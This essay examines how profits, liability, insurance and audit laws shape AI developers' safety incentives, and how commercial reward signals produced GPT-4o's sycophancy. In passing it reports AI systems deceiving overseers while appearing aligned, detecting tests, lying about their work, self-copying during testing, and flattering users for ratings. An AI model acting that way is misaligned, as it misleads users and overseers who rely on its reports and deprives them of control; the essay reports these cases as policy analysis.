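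Some safety methods pay for themselves. An "alignment windfall", the opposite of an alignment tax, is an investment that helps to align transformative AI and that the company also expects to raise its profits within about a year. The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training steers the model towards the ones they prefer. Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI, estimated that this step made up 5 to 20 percent of the cost of an early instruction-following version of GPT-3. Before OpenAI released GPT-4, an outside tester tried a version trained only to be helpful, and it suggested assassination as a way to slow AI progress. Few businesses would have bought that version, so the extra training protected OpenAI's revenue as well as the public.

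Customers pay only for the part of safety that they value. Suppose a safety method costs a developer $50 million. The developer will adopt it without outside pressure if it brings in $80 million of extra sales. But if it brings in $20 million, a developer that cares only about profit will leave it out, even if it would spare the public $1 billion of harm.

A company that discovers a safety method with a commercial edge has a reason to keep it secret, because its competitors could profit from it too. These methods may therefore spread more slowly than safety methods without a commercial edge.

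### Whether winning requires solving alignment

Some people who want to win the race make the bolder claim that no developer can win without solving alignment. They expect public attitudes to AI to shift as they did with Covid-19, which most Americans ignored in February 2020, a few weeks before much of the country shut down. As AI systems become more powerful, frightening demonstrations would alarm governments, journalists, employees and company directors. Nobody would then let a company release a system that many experts gave a 10 percent chance of killing everyone. A developer would need evidence of safety strong enough to convince sceptics, so even a selfish developer should start working on that evidence now.

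The argument holds even if society's reaction is uncertain. Suppose a new system would earn $200 billion, and there is a 50 percent chance that governments will block it unless the developer can prove it safe. The proof is then worth $100 billion to the developer.

But the argument depends on people recognising the danger. If a developer can train away the visible faults without fixing the underlying problem, it has a reason to build a system that passes inspection, which may be much cheaper than building a safe one. The pressure also applies mainly to released models, but developers use new models internally first, and a system that might escape human control is already dangerous then. Most of the pressure comes from governments and public opinion, so the argument is a better reason to expect strict regulation than to trust customers to reward safety.

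### Competition between client firms

Tsoy works out how much safety ordinary commercial pressure would produce when failures are frequent and expensive. In his model, one provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. They act in this order:

1. The provider decides how much safety training to give the model.
2. Each client firm bargains with the provider over its fee.
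3. Each client adds safety training of its own.
4. The clients decide how much to sell, which determines their prices and profits.

Accidents cost the clients money through lost reputation or penalties. The provider pays none of this, but it can charge more for a safer model because the model saves its clients money. Tsoy writes a client's cost per sale as:

**cost = a + b / Nᵝ**

Here *N* is the amount of useful safety data, *b* is the size of the accident costs that more data would reduce, and *β* is how fast they fall. If *β* is 1, doubling the data halves these costs. The remaining costs, *a*, include production and any accidents that no amount of data would prevent.

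A client's own data counts in full towards *N*, but the provider's data counts for less because it is less relevant to the client's business. Under one plausible assumption, 10,000 of the provider's examples count as much as 100 of the client's own.

A client that reduces its accident costs can sell more, partly by taking customers from its rivals. The industry gains nothing when a sale moves from one firm to another, so each client invests more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit.

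The table gives an example in which *β* is 1 and the clients' products are moderately similar. The numbers are amounts of safety data per client, scaled so that 100 is the amount that maximizes industry profit when there are two clients. "Market welfare" is industry profit plus customers' gains from buying the product, not counting any harm customers suffer in accidents.

| Clients | What each client chooses | Best for industry profit | Best for market welfare |
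|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 115 | 100 | 132 |
| 5 | 95 | 63 | 99 |
| 10 | 77 | 38 | 74 |

When five firms compete, each uses about 50 percent more safety data than would maximize the industry's profit. But each uses less than it would with only one rival, because it sells less and so saves less by preventing accidents. More competition can therefore make products less safe even as it pushes firms' use of safety data further above the level that would maximize the industry's profit.

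Suppose the accidents that data could prevent do as much harm to customers as to the clients, and nobody compensates the customers. With five clients, counting this harm raises the best amount of data from 99 to about 133, well above the 95 that the clients choose. Harm to bystanders would have the same effect.

The provider's safety work benefits every client at once, but the provider has to bargain for its share of the benefit. If it gets half and charges a flat subscription, it might buy only a quarter of the safety data that would maximize the industry's profit. The clients would gain by jointly paying it to do more, but each negotiates separately.

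As long as the clients do some safety training themselves, they make up for what the provider leaves out, so its underinvestment makes safety more expensive without making products less safe. With enough clients, however, the provider may do all the training, and its choice alone then determines how safe the products are. With 50 clients and otherwise similar assumptions, the amount of useful safety data the clients have would be about 14 percent below what is best for market welfare.

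Tsoy argues that competition between several providers would lower their fees but leave investment in safety unchanged. This is only partly reassuring, because his model gives providers no reward for finishing first and so no reason to rush. He also assumes that safety training never makes an AI system less useful, and he leaves out catastrophic risks.

### Competition between providers with motives of their own

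An AI provider may want something its users don't, such as to sell them a sponsor's products. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) proves that competition can serve users well even if every provider has motives like this.

They use the example of drug companies that sponsor models to advise doctors. Suppose there are two such companies. Both want patients to recover, but each also gains when doctors prescribe its own drug and loses when they prescribe the other's. At first, the doctor uses company A's model, which recommends A's drug to everyone, and 60 percent of patients recover. An honest model would recommend each drug to half the patients, and 80 percent would recover. With made-up numbers for the companies' bias, the payoffs are:

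| | A's biased model | An honest model |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Company A | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Company B | 0.3 | 0.8 |

Company A prefers the biased model. But company B would do much better if the doctor used an honest model, so it offers one and the doctor switches.

The general proof follows the same reasoning. Any provider can win over a user by offering a perfectly honest model. If no provider wants to, each must like the current outcome at least as much as the one an honest model would bring. But in the example the companies' payoffs average out to the doctor's, so they cannot both prefer an outcome that is worse for the doctor.

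For the theorem to apply, therefore, some weighted average of the providers' payoffs, with no negative weights, must come close to the user's payoff after adding or subtracting a constant. If the remaining difference is never more than *ε*, the user loses at most 2*ε* compared with using a perfectly aligned model, even if nobody knows the weights.

A bias that all the providers share does not average out. If both drug companies prefer any prescription to none, neither has a reason to offer a model that tells doctors to try exercise first. Suppose each company values a prescription at 0.2 more than the patient's recovery justifies. The closest mix is then off by 0.1, and under the theorem the doctor could lose as much as 0.2. AI developers probably share several biases. For example, they all tend to earn more when people use their products more, and none of them pays the full cost of harm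 to outsiders.

### How well the theorem's condition holds

Collina and colleagues tested the condition by having a language model rate 1,000 moral scenarios and treating its ratings as the user's. They reworded the instructions in 100 ways to produce 100 imperfect copies. The best weighted mix of the copies had about 52 percent less error than the best single copy. In a similar test against people's actual film ratings, the reduction was about 75 percent. A mix of nine language models also matched individual Americans' answers to opinion surveys better than any single model did.

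These tests are encouraging, but they measure average error, while the simplest form of the theorem limits the error for every possible outcome. A mix could be close on most questions and far off on the few that matter most. The 100 copies were also either failed attempts to imitate one user or variations on a few characters, such as a utilitarian or an action-film fan. Real companies, by contrast, may be biased in the same direction because they earn money in the same way.

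The researchers also simulated small markets with up to six providers, using mostly invented payoffs. The user always did at least as well as the theorem predicts, and often better. In most cases, adding a second provider significantly improved the user's results, which suggests that a market may not need many competitors to serve users well.

Real markets have many users who want different things. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition*, find that a similar guarantee can hold for every user if providers can tailor their models to individual users. If each provider must offer everyone the same model, as with a downloadable model, the guarantee can fail completely. A provider may withhold information that would help one user because another user would act on it in a way the provider dislikes. A stricter condition, with some further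 assumptions, restores the guarantee, but opinion-survey data fit it less well.

Both papers assume that users can evaluate every model before choosing one and then use it as well as possible. The guarantee also covers only what users want, and a provider can attract criminals by giving them the help they want with a cyberattack.

### What buyers can observe

When buyers can't tell good products from bad ones, the good ones may disappear. Suppose a trustworthy AI system is worth $100 to a buyer and costs $80 to supply, while an untrustworthy one is worth $40 and costs $30. If half the systems on sale are trustworthy and buyers can't tell which, a system is worth $70 to them on average, and they will pay no more than that. That doesn't cover the cost of a trustworthy system, so suppliers of trustworthy systems leave the market and only untrustworthy ones remain.

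*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI is what economists call a market for lemons, in which buyers cannot tell good products from bad, because they cannot distinguish companies that invest in safety from companies that only advertise it. A company can publish its test results, but this may put it at a disadvantage. Documenting its model's weaknesses gives regulators, competitors and people who might sue it evidence to use against it, a problem that a rival can avoid by disclosing little.

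The lemons argument is weaker for faults that buyers discover through use. Suppose one model makes a serious error in 1 of every 1,000 tasks and another in 10 of every 1,000. A company that gives each model 1,000 tasks will usually see the difference and can buy the better one without understanding how either works.

Customers' experience is almost useless for comparing developers' risks of catastrophe. Suppose one developer's systems have a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and another's have a 1 in 100,000 chance. The first developer is 100 times as dangerous, but it still has a 99.8 percent chance of going two years without a catastrophe, so both developers' customers will almost certainly have had the same experience.

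Customers could rely on experts instead. Perhaps only a few hundred people could check a technical argument that a very advanced system is safe, but a government institute or a trusted evaluator could tell everyone else whether the argument is sound. Many drivers look at crash-test ratings even though few understand the tests. The experts would still need a reliable test, and Papakonstantinou and colleagues warn that advanced models increasingly detect when someone is testing them and change their behaviour.

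### Who suffers when a system fails

Even a perfectly informed customer has little selfish reason to pay for other people's safety. Askell and colleagues give the example of a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagen vehicles whose brakes might have been faulty. Drivers will pay for good brakes because a crash could kill them, and good brakes also protect pedestrians. But the buyer of an AI system is sometimes in no danger. If a court buys biased software to predict whether defendants will reoffend, it is the defendants who may go to jail because of the bias.

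Askell and colleagues explain that a company may want to prevent misuse but find that the safeguards cost more than it gets back, unless the law makes it pay for the harm. Microsoft encountered this problem with facial recognition, which governments can use to suppress political speech. It called for rules requiring every company to invest in safeguards.

Customers would be among the victims of an AI catastrophe, so they have more reason than the court to care about the risk. But a single customer, like the client in AI Impacts' example of the AI lawyer, could barely change the danger by switching.

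### Whether small failures give warning of large ones

If everyday AI failures have the same causes as catastrophes, customers who punish companies for everyday failures also help prevent catastrophes. But this works only if the everyday failures, such as an AI agent deleting a customer's files, happen while there is still time to learn from them.

Researchers who worry about deceptive alignment doubt that customers will reward safety. A deceptively aligned system has goals its developers did not intend, but behaves well because people would otherwise retrain or replace it. It might give excellent service for years, and customers would reward the developer, even though its good everyday behaviour would be little evidence that it was safe.

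Laboratory experiments could give customers the warning they lack. If researchers repeatedly caught one company's models plotting against their users in tests, customers might avoid that company before anyone was hurt. They have a selfish reason to, because a system that would betray its users could steal from them.

Warnings also help less if progress is sudden. Askell and colleagues note that a company that jumped far ahead of its competitors could gain a large advantage before the market responded. It might seize resources or undermine its rivals, and losing customers would then hardly matter to it.

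### How buyers and investors have responded

Investors sometimes punish mistakes severely, but the punishment may have little to do with how much harm the mistake did. In February 2023, Google's parent company, Alphabet, briefly lost about $100 billion in market value after an advertisement for its new chatbot included a harmless factual error. Investors may have worried mainly that Google was falling behind Microsoft and OpenAI, in which case the episode would have encouraged Google to hurry.

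In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, one of its main chatbot models, after users complained that it flattered them too much. That same year, though, some people noticed newer models lying about the work they had done and used them anyway because the models were more capable. These are anecdotes, but they fit the idea that customers object to faults they can see and will tolerate some of them for better performance.

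A paper by Papakonstantinou and colleagues cites a 2026 survey of 56 people who work in venture capital. Seventy-three percent agreed that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices are likely to do better financially. Only 27 percent felt that their firms had expertise in the subject, and only 14 percent, or about eight people, rated their own ability to assess AI risks as good. This supports the claim that investors cannot identify the safer companies. But the sample is small, the survey recorded opinions rather than purchases, and the Digital Trust Council, which published the paper, advocates certification as the solution.

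The general public is sceptical of AI companies too. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 59 percent of Americans and 55 percent of AI experts had little or no confidence that companies would develop and use AI responsibly. Distrust would give companies a reason to become safer if it led customers to switch to a competitor, but someone who distrusts every developer equally has no competitor they trust more.

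Surveys by Bain and IBM suggest that companies that invest in responsible AI can adopt AI faster. Both firms sell advice or software to businesses adopting AI, so they have an interest in this conclusion. Well-run companies might also be better at both, without the investment speeding up adoption. Changes in sales after serious incidents would be better evidence, as would any extra price buyers pay for a safer model of similar ability.

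### Companies that sell safety

If developers don't supply enough safety, other companies could sell it. Ralston, in *How profits can drive AI safety*, compares this opportunity to cybersecurity, which he describes as a $300 billion industry that makes online business possible. He runs the Safe AI Fund, which invests in such start-ups. One verifies where in the world an AI model is running, another develops insurance standards for AI agents, and a third protects small businesses from cyberattacks.

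Supporters of safety companies point out that these companies can raise far more money than charities can. By one estimate, investors put about $190 billion of venture capital into AI in 2025. If 1 percent of that had gone to safety companies, they would have received more than three times what the largest philanthropic funders gave. Sales also show whether a product solves a problem somebody has, whereas a research group can work on the wrong problem for years. Once a safety tool is on sale, a government can also more easily require companies to use it.

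The comparison with cybersecurity also suggests that these companies will be most useful in dealing with losses that a customer or insurer would bear. Businesses buy security mainly to protect their own data and money, and most of the products Ralston describes address losses of this kind. Ralston concedes that profit alone is unlikely to solve the most serious dangers, including existential threats from misaligned systems, and says they need public investment and international cooperation. His concession is more credible because he has a financial interest in the success of safety companies.

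Critics worry that start-ups will drop their original purpose when investors want faster growth. They also argue that unreliability is one of the few things slowing AI down, so a company that sells reliability may speed up the spread of systems that nobody fully controls. Similarly, better safety research speeds up the developers in Gan's race model. A tool that fixes everyday errors without making catastrophes less likely could raise the overall risk, because it would encourage wider use.

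## Whether liability, insurance and audits can put a price on the risk

Customers have little selfish reason to pay for the safety of bystanders, but courts can make a developer compensate the people it injures. A developer that expects to pay for all the harm its systems do has as much reason to prevent a $1 million loss to a stranger as a $1 million loss of its own.

### Negligence and strict liability

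In theory, several liability rules lead companies to take the right amount of care if the companies are rational and well informed and the courts work as intended. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* starts from this result and examines what goes wrong in practice, which depends partly on whether the rule is negligence or strict liability.

Under negligence, victims win only if they prove the company failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, the company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. American law applies strict liability to activities that are uncommon and remain dangerous to others even when people take care. Gabriel Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger as examples. Weil, a law professor, thinks developing frontier AI belongs in the same group.

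Suppose a release would cause an expected $300 million of harm to outsiders, and a $20 million test would reduce this to $200 million. If courts consider the test reasonable, a negligence rule gives the developer a good reason to run it. But once it has run the test, it owes nothing for the remaining $200 million. If the release earns $150 million after the cost of the test, the developer goes ahead. Under strict liability, it would expect to lose $50 million, so it would hold the system back until it was safer.

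Strict liability also encourages precautions that courts don't know about. If the developer's researchers think of a safety check that costs $10 million and would prevent another $60 million of harm, a developer liable only for negligence can skip it, because victims would struggle to prove that a careful company would have done it. This is a serious problem for AI, since developers usually know more about their systems than anyone who might sue them.

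But strict liability can stop releases that would benefit society overall. If customers would gain $100 million more than they pay, the tested release is worth $50 million to society after subtracting the harm. The developer would still cancel it, because it would pay for all the harm and keep only part of the benefit.

In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil argues that current American law falls short because it requires victims to prove negligence and greatly limits punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation. He is highly confident in this description of the law but says his proposed changes are much more controversial.

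### When the harm is larger than the company

Liability cannot make a company pay more than it has. If a developer with assets of $100 billion does $10 trillion of harm, its victims can collect at most 1 percent of their losses. If the chance of this is 1 in 1,000 a year, the expected harm is $10 billion a year, but the developer's expected liability is at most $100 million. A precaution that halves the chance is worth $5 billion a year to society but saves the developer at most $50 million a year in liability. A developer that considered only its liability would refuse to pay $1 billion for that precaution.

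Limited assets also give a company a small incentive to take more care, because money it spends on precautions would have gone to its victims anyway if it later went bankrupt. With a 1 in 1,000 chance of bankruptcy, this lowers the effective cost of precautions by only a tenth of one percent.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* cites strong evidence from environmental law that companies take less care when they are judgment-proof, meaning they cannot pay for the damage they cause. It doubts that the largest AI developers are judgment-proof, but it tests this against a liability of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers will cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could each pay that, but none of them could pay $10 trillion, which is several times what any of them was worth when the article appeared in late 2025. Smaller developers could fail after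 a much smaller accident.

No court could collect damages after an existential catastrophe, so a developer's expected liability for one is zero, however large the developer is. Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI comes from disasters in which compensation would not be feasible. If he is right, ordinary damages would not account for most of the expected harm.

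### Charging for a catastrophe in advance

Weil proposes that courts make developers pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens. If an AI system causes a smaller accident that shows its developer also risked a catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages for that larger risk.

Suppose a release has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a disaster that would do $10 trillion of harm and leave nobody able to collect damages. The expected harm is $100 million. To make the developer bear that cost before any disaster happens, punitive damages for a smaller accident must equal $100 million divided by the chance of that accident. The table shows what this would mean for a developer with $100 billion, excluding compensation for the smaller accident itself.

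| Chance of the smaller accident | Punitive damages needed | Share of the catastrophic risk the developer would pay for |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | $1 billion | 100% |
| 1 in 100 | $10 billion | 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | $100 billion | 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | $1 trillion | 10% |

The proposal therefore works best when smaller accidents are much more common than catastrophes. It also works poorly for extinction, because a developer may not have enough money to cover the risk. If the lives of all Americans are valued at $3,400 trillion, as above, a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing them is an expected harm of $34 billion. Because the developer pays only if the smaller accident happens, that accident would need at least a 34 percent chance of happening for a developer with $100 billion to cover the whole risk.

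Insurance could allow plaintiffs to collect somewhat larger awards. The Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* describes a fuller version of Weil's plan, in which developers must carry more liability insurance as their models gain more dangerous capabilities.

A court would also have to estimate the chance of something that has never happened. In the example, an expert who put the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 10,000 would recommend damages ten times as large as one who put it at 1 in 100,000. Judges and juries would have little basis for choosing between them, so a developer might be unable to predict the award and plan its precautions accordingly.

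Developers might also learn to prevent the smaller accidents without making a catastrophe less likely. In the second row of the table, the developer expects to pay $100 million in punitive damages. A $30 million patch that halves the chance of the smaller accident would save $50 million in expected damages, so it is a good investment even if the chance of catastrophe stays the same. The public would then get fewer warnings of the same danger. If courts noticed that warnings had become rarer, they could double the damages to remove the reward for the patch, but they would need to know how often such accidents would happen.

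Weil concedes that liability could give companies strong reasons to prevent the smaller harms that serve as warnings while doing little about the catastrophic risk. He would allow punitive damages only to the extent that the cheapest ways of preventing the smaller harm would also have reduced the catastrophic risk. An AI's escape from a badly secured test might qualify, because better security would help against both, but a chatbot's wrong advice about a refund probably would not.

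A developer facing $10 billion in damages for a $100 million accident would also have a strong reason to hide it. The plan therefore needs rules requiring companies to report accidents, and protection for employees who reveal them.

Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung see a smaller role for lawsuits, which they think should mostly fill gaps until governments regulate frontier AI directly. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, answers that liability directly addresses the core problem. His case is strong for harms that a developer can pay for, because the developer can then look for the cheapest precaution instead of following a rule that may be out of date. But if no smaller accident came before a disaster, his plan would give courts no chance to act beforehand.

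### How an insurer can make a developer more careful

Suppose a developer has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $20 billion of harm, and could afford to pay for all of it. Its expected loss is $20 million a year. Better containment of models during testing would cost $5 million a year and halve the chance of harm, cutting the expected loss by $10 million a year. An uninsured developer that knew these numbers would therefore pay for the containment.

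If the developer then buys full insurance at a flat $25 million a year, containment no longer saves it any money, so it stops paying for containment. This problem is called moral hazard. But if the insurer inspects its customers and cuts the premium by $10 million for good containment, the developer has the same incentive to pay for containment as it had before it bought insurance.

Insurance can help more when the developer underestimates the danger. A developer that puts the chance at 1 in 10,000 thinks the containment would save only $1 million a year, so it would not adopt it without insurance. An insurer that puts the chance at 1 in 1,000 still offers the $10 million discount, and the developer takes it whatever it believes about the risk.

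Insurers can also make customers bear part of each loss, refuse to cover companies that lack certain precautions, and refuse to pay when a customer has been grossly negligent. They can fund research too. American car insurers jointly set up an institute that develops safety technology and rates how well vehicles protect people in a crash. A few large insurers could organise this much more easily than millions of drivers.

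Critics of regulation by insurance point out that insurers have underpriced risks to win customers, and that some have encouraged customers to avoid liability by ticking boxes or hiding information. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* accepts both points and argues that insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's efforts to reduce risk more than make up for the moral hazard that insurance creates. Whether they do depends on the kind of customer, risk and insurer, and on how insurers compete.

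Frontier AI risk is hard to price because no one has the necessary accident records. If honest estimates of the yearly chance of a $20 billion loss range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, the fair premium for covering it ranges from $2 million to $200 million. Competing insurers therefore face a winner's curse of their own, because the one with the lowest estimate will usually sell the policy and also see the least need to demand precautions.

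### The case for compulsory cover

According to the article, insurance could help most with catastrophic accidents that hurt third parties. Its example is a model that copies itself to other servers during testing and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down. Customers already put some pressure on developers to prevent everyday product failures, so insurers could add less there.

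Developers are unlikely to buy this cover by choice. The overconfident developer expects to lose $2 million a year and will not pay $25 million to insure against it. A developer that could not pay for a catastrophe has even less reason to insure, because bankruptcy already limits its loss. The article therefore recommends that governments require insurance, with a narrow design:

- The requirement would apply to a few major developers and to catastrophic risks, which ordinary policies exclude.
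- A single specialised insurer would provide the cover, ideally a mutual, which is an insurer that its customers own.
- Developers could not use a pure captive, an insurer that one company owns to cover its own risks.

A single insurer would not have to cut prices to keep customers, and it would benefit from safety research that made any customer less dangerous. In a mutual, each developer would help to pay for the others' accidents, so it would have a reason to insist that they take precautions. A pure captive would provide neither benefit, because the premium would stay within the same company. The article also finds that insurance works best when the law makes developers liable without proof of fault, partly because customers then have less room to argue that they should not have to pay.

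Competing AI companies that owned a mutual insurer would share its losses, but they would still all want low premiums and easy inspections. The public would bear any loss above the policy limit, so the rules for such an insurer would need to give outsiders some control over its standards.

Compulsory insurance would also add little money for victims of the largest disasters. A developer with $100 billion in assets could pay 1 percent of a $10 trillion loss, and $20 billion of insurance would raise that to 1.2 percent. According to the article, all American property and casualty insurers together hold about $1.1 trillion in capital beyond their obligations, roughly a ninth of that loss. The main benefit would have to come from insurers' inspections, which would reduce the risk of the worst disasters if the same precautions prevented both large and very large accidents. That is plausible for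 secure testing but unproven for misaligned systems.

One proposal is for governments to insure against disasters too large for the market. A developer with a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of causing $10 trillion of harm would pay a premium of $100 million a year, which the government could spend on safety. This would in effect be a tax on risk. Unlike Weil's plan, it would not require a smaller accident to happen first, but officials would have to make the same uncertain estimate of the risk that courts would make under his plan.

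### What insurers covered in 2025

By late 2025, very few insurance policies offered cover written specifically for AI, although this was beginning to change. Developers relied mainly on older kinds of policy. Technology errors and omissions insurance might pay if a coding agent introduced a bug into a customer's software, and general liability insurance might pay if a machine containing an AI system injured someone. Some cyber policies might pay if an agent made a data breach worse.

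Insurance brokers expected these policies, along with those other businesses hold, to cover most of the AI losses seen so far, such as invented facts and copyright violations. When a policy is ambiguous, courts tend to side with the policyholder. Insurers learned how costly this can be in the 2010s, when some discovered that their ordinary property and casualty policies exposed them to cyber losses. The reinsurer Swiss Re warned in 2024 of a similar problem with "silent AI".

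Insurers responded with more exclusions. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* cites a November 2025 trade article reporting that Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, would introduce exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies.

Insurance coverage for catastrophes already had large gaps. Existing policies almost always exclude war-like acts, nuclear harm and failures of critical infrastructure. They also limit what the insurer pays for any one error. If a policy has a limit of $5 million per claim and a single data breach leads to 50 lawsuits, the insurer pays at most $5 million for all of them.

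Insurance exclusions for AI do not necessarily make developers less careful. A rich developer that loses its coverage must pay for its own accidents, which removes the moral hazard that insurance created. A poor developer still cannot pay for the accidents it causes. Without coverage, no insurer has a reason to inspect either developer.

### Private regulators and who pays them

Licensed private regulators could check developers even where insurers will not. In 2023 Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed "regulatory markets" for AI. The government would decide what results it wanted and license private companies to find ways of achieving them. Each developer would have to hire one of these regulators and follow its rules. Competition among the regulators might produce better and cheaper ways to check safety than a government agency could develop alone.

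Competition among auditors helps only if developers want a good one, and a developer that chooses and pays its own auditor may prefer a lenient one. Suppose an auditor earns $5 million a year from a developer and hopes to keep the contract for ten years. A damaging report could lose it up to $50 million, even if this year's fee doesn't depend on the findings. Auditors known to be strict may also win fewer new customers. Inspectors in other industries have responded to this kind of pressure.

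The temptation grows if passing an audit protects the developer in court. An early version of California's SB 813 proposed something close to a regulatory market. The state's attorney general would have licensed private bodies for renewable three-year terms to certify AI models, according to the bill history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). If a certified model injured someone or damaged property, courts would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. If a certificate lowered the chance of losing a $1 billion lawsuit from 50 to 20 percent, it would be worth $300 million to the developer, far more than an audit costs.

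A government can weaken this conflict by choosing the auditor itself and paying with a levy on all developers. It can also withdraw the licences of auditors who miss obvious problems. Alternatively, the insurer could hire the auditor, because an insurer that relies on a lenient report may have to pay for the accident. But the insurer has no direct financial stake in losses above the policy limit, so this works better for a $5 billion accident than for a $10 trillion one.

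### The Illinois and California laws

In July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require independent audits of frontier developers, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) report in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) applies the requirement to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations and whose annual revenue, including that of affiliates, is above $500 million.

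From January 1, 2028, each of these companies must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The act defines these as risks that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of property damage. The incident must involve a model that helps with weapons of mass destruction, commits serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. Each company must also hire an outside auditor every year to check that it complies.

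The auditor can see all the material it reasonably needs, though the developer may forbid copying or require the auditor to read documents at the developer's premises. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. These rules prevent open bribery, but the developer can still hire a different auditor the following year.

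The developer also sets its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, so an auditor can find that a company has kept its promises even if the promises were weak. Like the audits in Gan's race model, the Illinois audit does not limit how fast a company may develop AI.

The fines are too small to make a large developer pay anything like the full cost of its risks. The Illinois General Assembly's bill caps them at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and only the attorney general can sue to collect them. A $3 million fine would barely change the incentives of the company in the earlier example, which would lose $5 billion in profit from a month's delay.

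The audits may have more effect through ordinary lawsuits. The act gives victims no new right to sue, but it doesn't change their existing rights. Developers must keep the full audit report for as long as they deploy a model and for five years afterwards. If a report described a fault and the developer ignored it, victims who obtained the report could use it to prove negligence. Having to prove negligence is one of the obstacles Weil identifies.

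The act also makes developers report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, which makes accidents harder to hide. But it defines these incidents narrowly. If a model escaped control and did $100 million of damage without injuring anyone, the developer might not have to report it unless the model had deceived its developer. Weil's plan depends on courts learning about accidents of this size.

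California took a different approach in September 2026. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028, to write criteria for approving "independent verification organizations". These auditors must show expertise in assessing AI risks and remain free from the control of the companies they assess. Those companies may pay them at market rates, but again the payment cannot depend on the findings. The agency must also set procedures for suspending or removing an auditor's approval, for example after misrepresentations or conflicts of interest.

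SB 813 does not require developers to hire an approved auditor, and it no longer includes the early version's presumption of reasonable care. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit under the state's standards is relevant but not conclusive evidence. Developers therefore have less to gain from a lenient auditor, but also less reason to pay for an audit.

A companion bill, AB 1405, became law on the same day (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). It creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive, a trade publication. Illinois requires audits but has no list of approved auditors, so a developer might meet its duty there by hiring an auditor that California has approved. That auditor would have a reputation and a state approval to protect, though the developer would still be paying for the audit.

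## How commercial goals shape what AI systems learn to do

Commercial pressure skews training towards what sells, because developers score a model's answers by proxies for revenue, such as user ratings, sales, or how often people return. Training reinforces any behaviour that raises the score, including behaviour that harms users or the public in ways the score doesn't measure.

### When flattery scores higher

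Suppose 100 people ask a chatbot whether their business plans are good, and 60 of the plans are sound. Ninety percent of the people who hear praise click a thumbs-up, compared with 50 percent of those who hear criticism.

Suppose an accurate chatbot praises 60 people and criticises 40. If 90% of those it praises and half of those it criticises click thumbs-up, it gets 54 + 20 = 74 thumbs-up. A flattering chatbot that praises all 100 gets 90, so training on thumbs-up pushes the model towards flattery. If honest criticism would have saved each of the 40 people from losing $10,000, the flattery gains 16 clicks but costs users $400,000. The ratings don't reflect this loss because people click before they lose the money.

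Developers usually combine several scores. Suppose this developer adds a score for correctness and gives it 0.6 times the weight of approval. The accurate chatbot gets 0.74 + 0.6 = 1.34, which beats the flattering one, which is right about 60 percent of the plans and gets 0.90 + 0.36 = 1.26. If the developer then doubles the weight on approval, the totals become 2.08 and 2.16, and the flattering chatbot scores higher even though the test of correctness hasn't changed.

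Later ratings could correct the error. If the developer asked again after a year and only 20 percent of the people with bad plans still approved of the praise, the flattering chatbot would get 62 thumbs-up. The accurate one would still get 74 if its users had not changed their minds.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company already rated answers on whether they were correct, helpful and safe and whether users liked them, among other things. The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

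The checks before release had the same weakness as the training. OpenAI tested the update on a small number of users, and their clicks, preferences and usage looked good. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no release test for sycophancy and relied on the user results. It completed the rollout on April 25 and started to reverse it three days later. In a shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

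The New York Times interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). The article reports that by April 2025, the rate at which people returned each day or week had become an important measure inside the company. Four employees said that users in a trial of a new version of ChatGPT preferred it and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought the new version was too inclined to keep conversations going.

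OpenAI says it tracks return visits to ChatGPT because they show that people find it useful. That is often true, but people also return to a chatbot that flatters them, and the return rate doesn't distinguish between these reasons.

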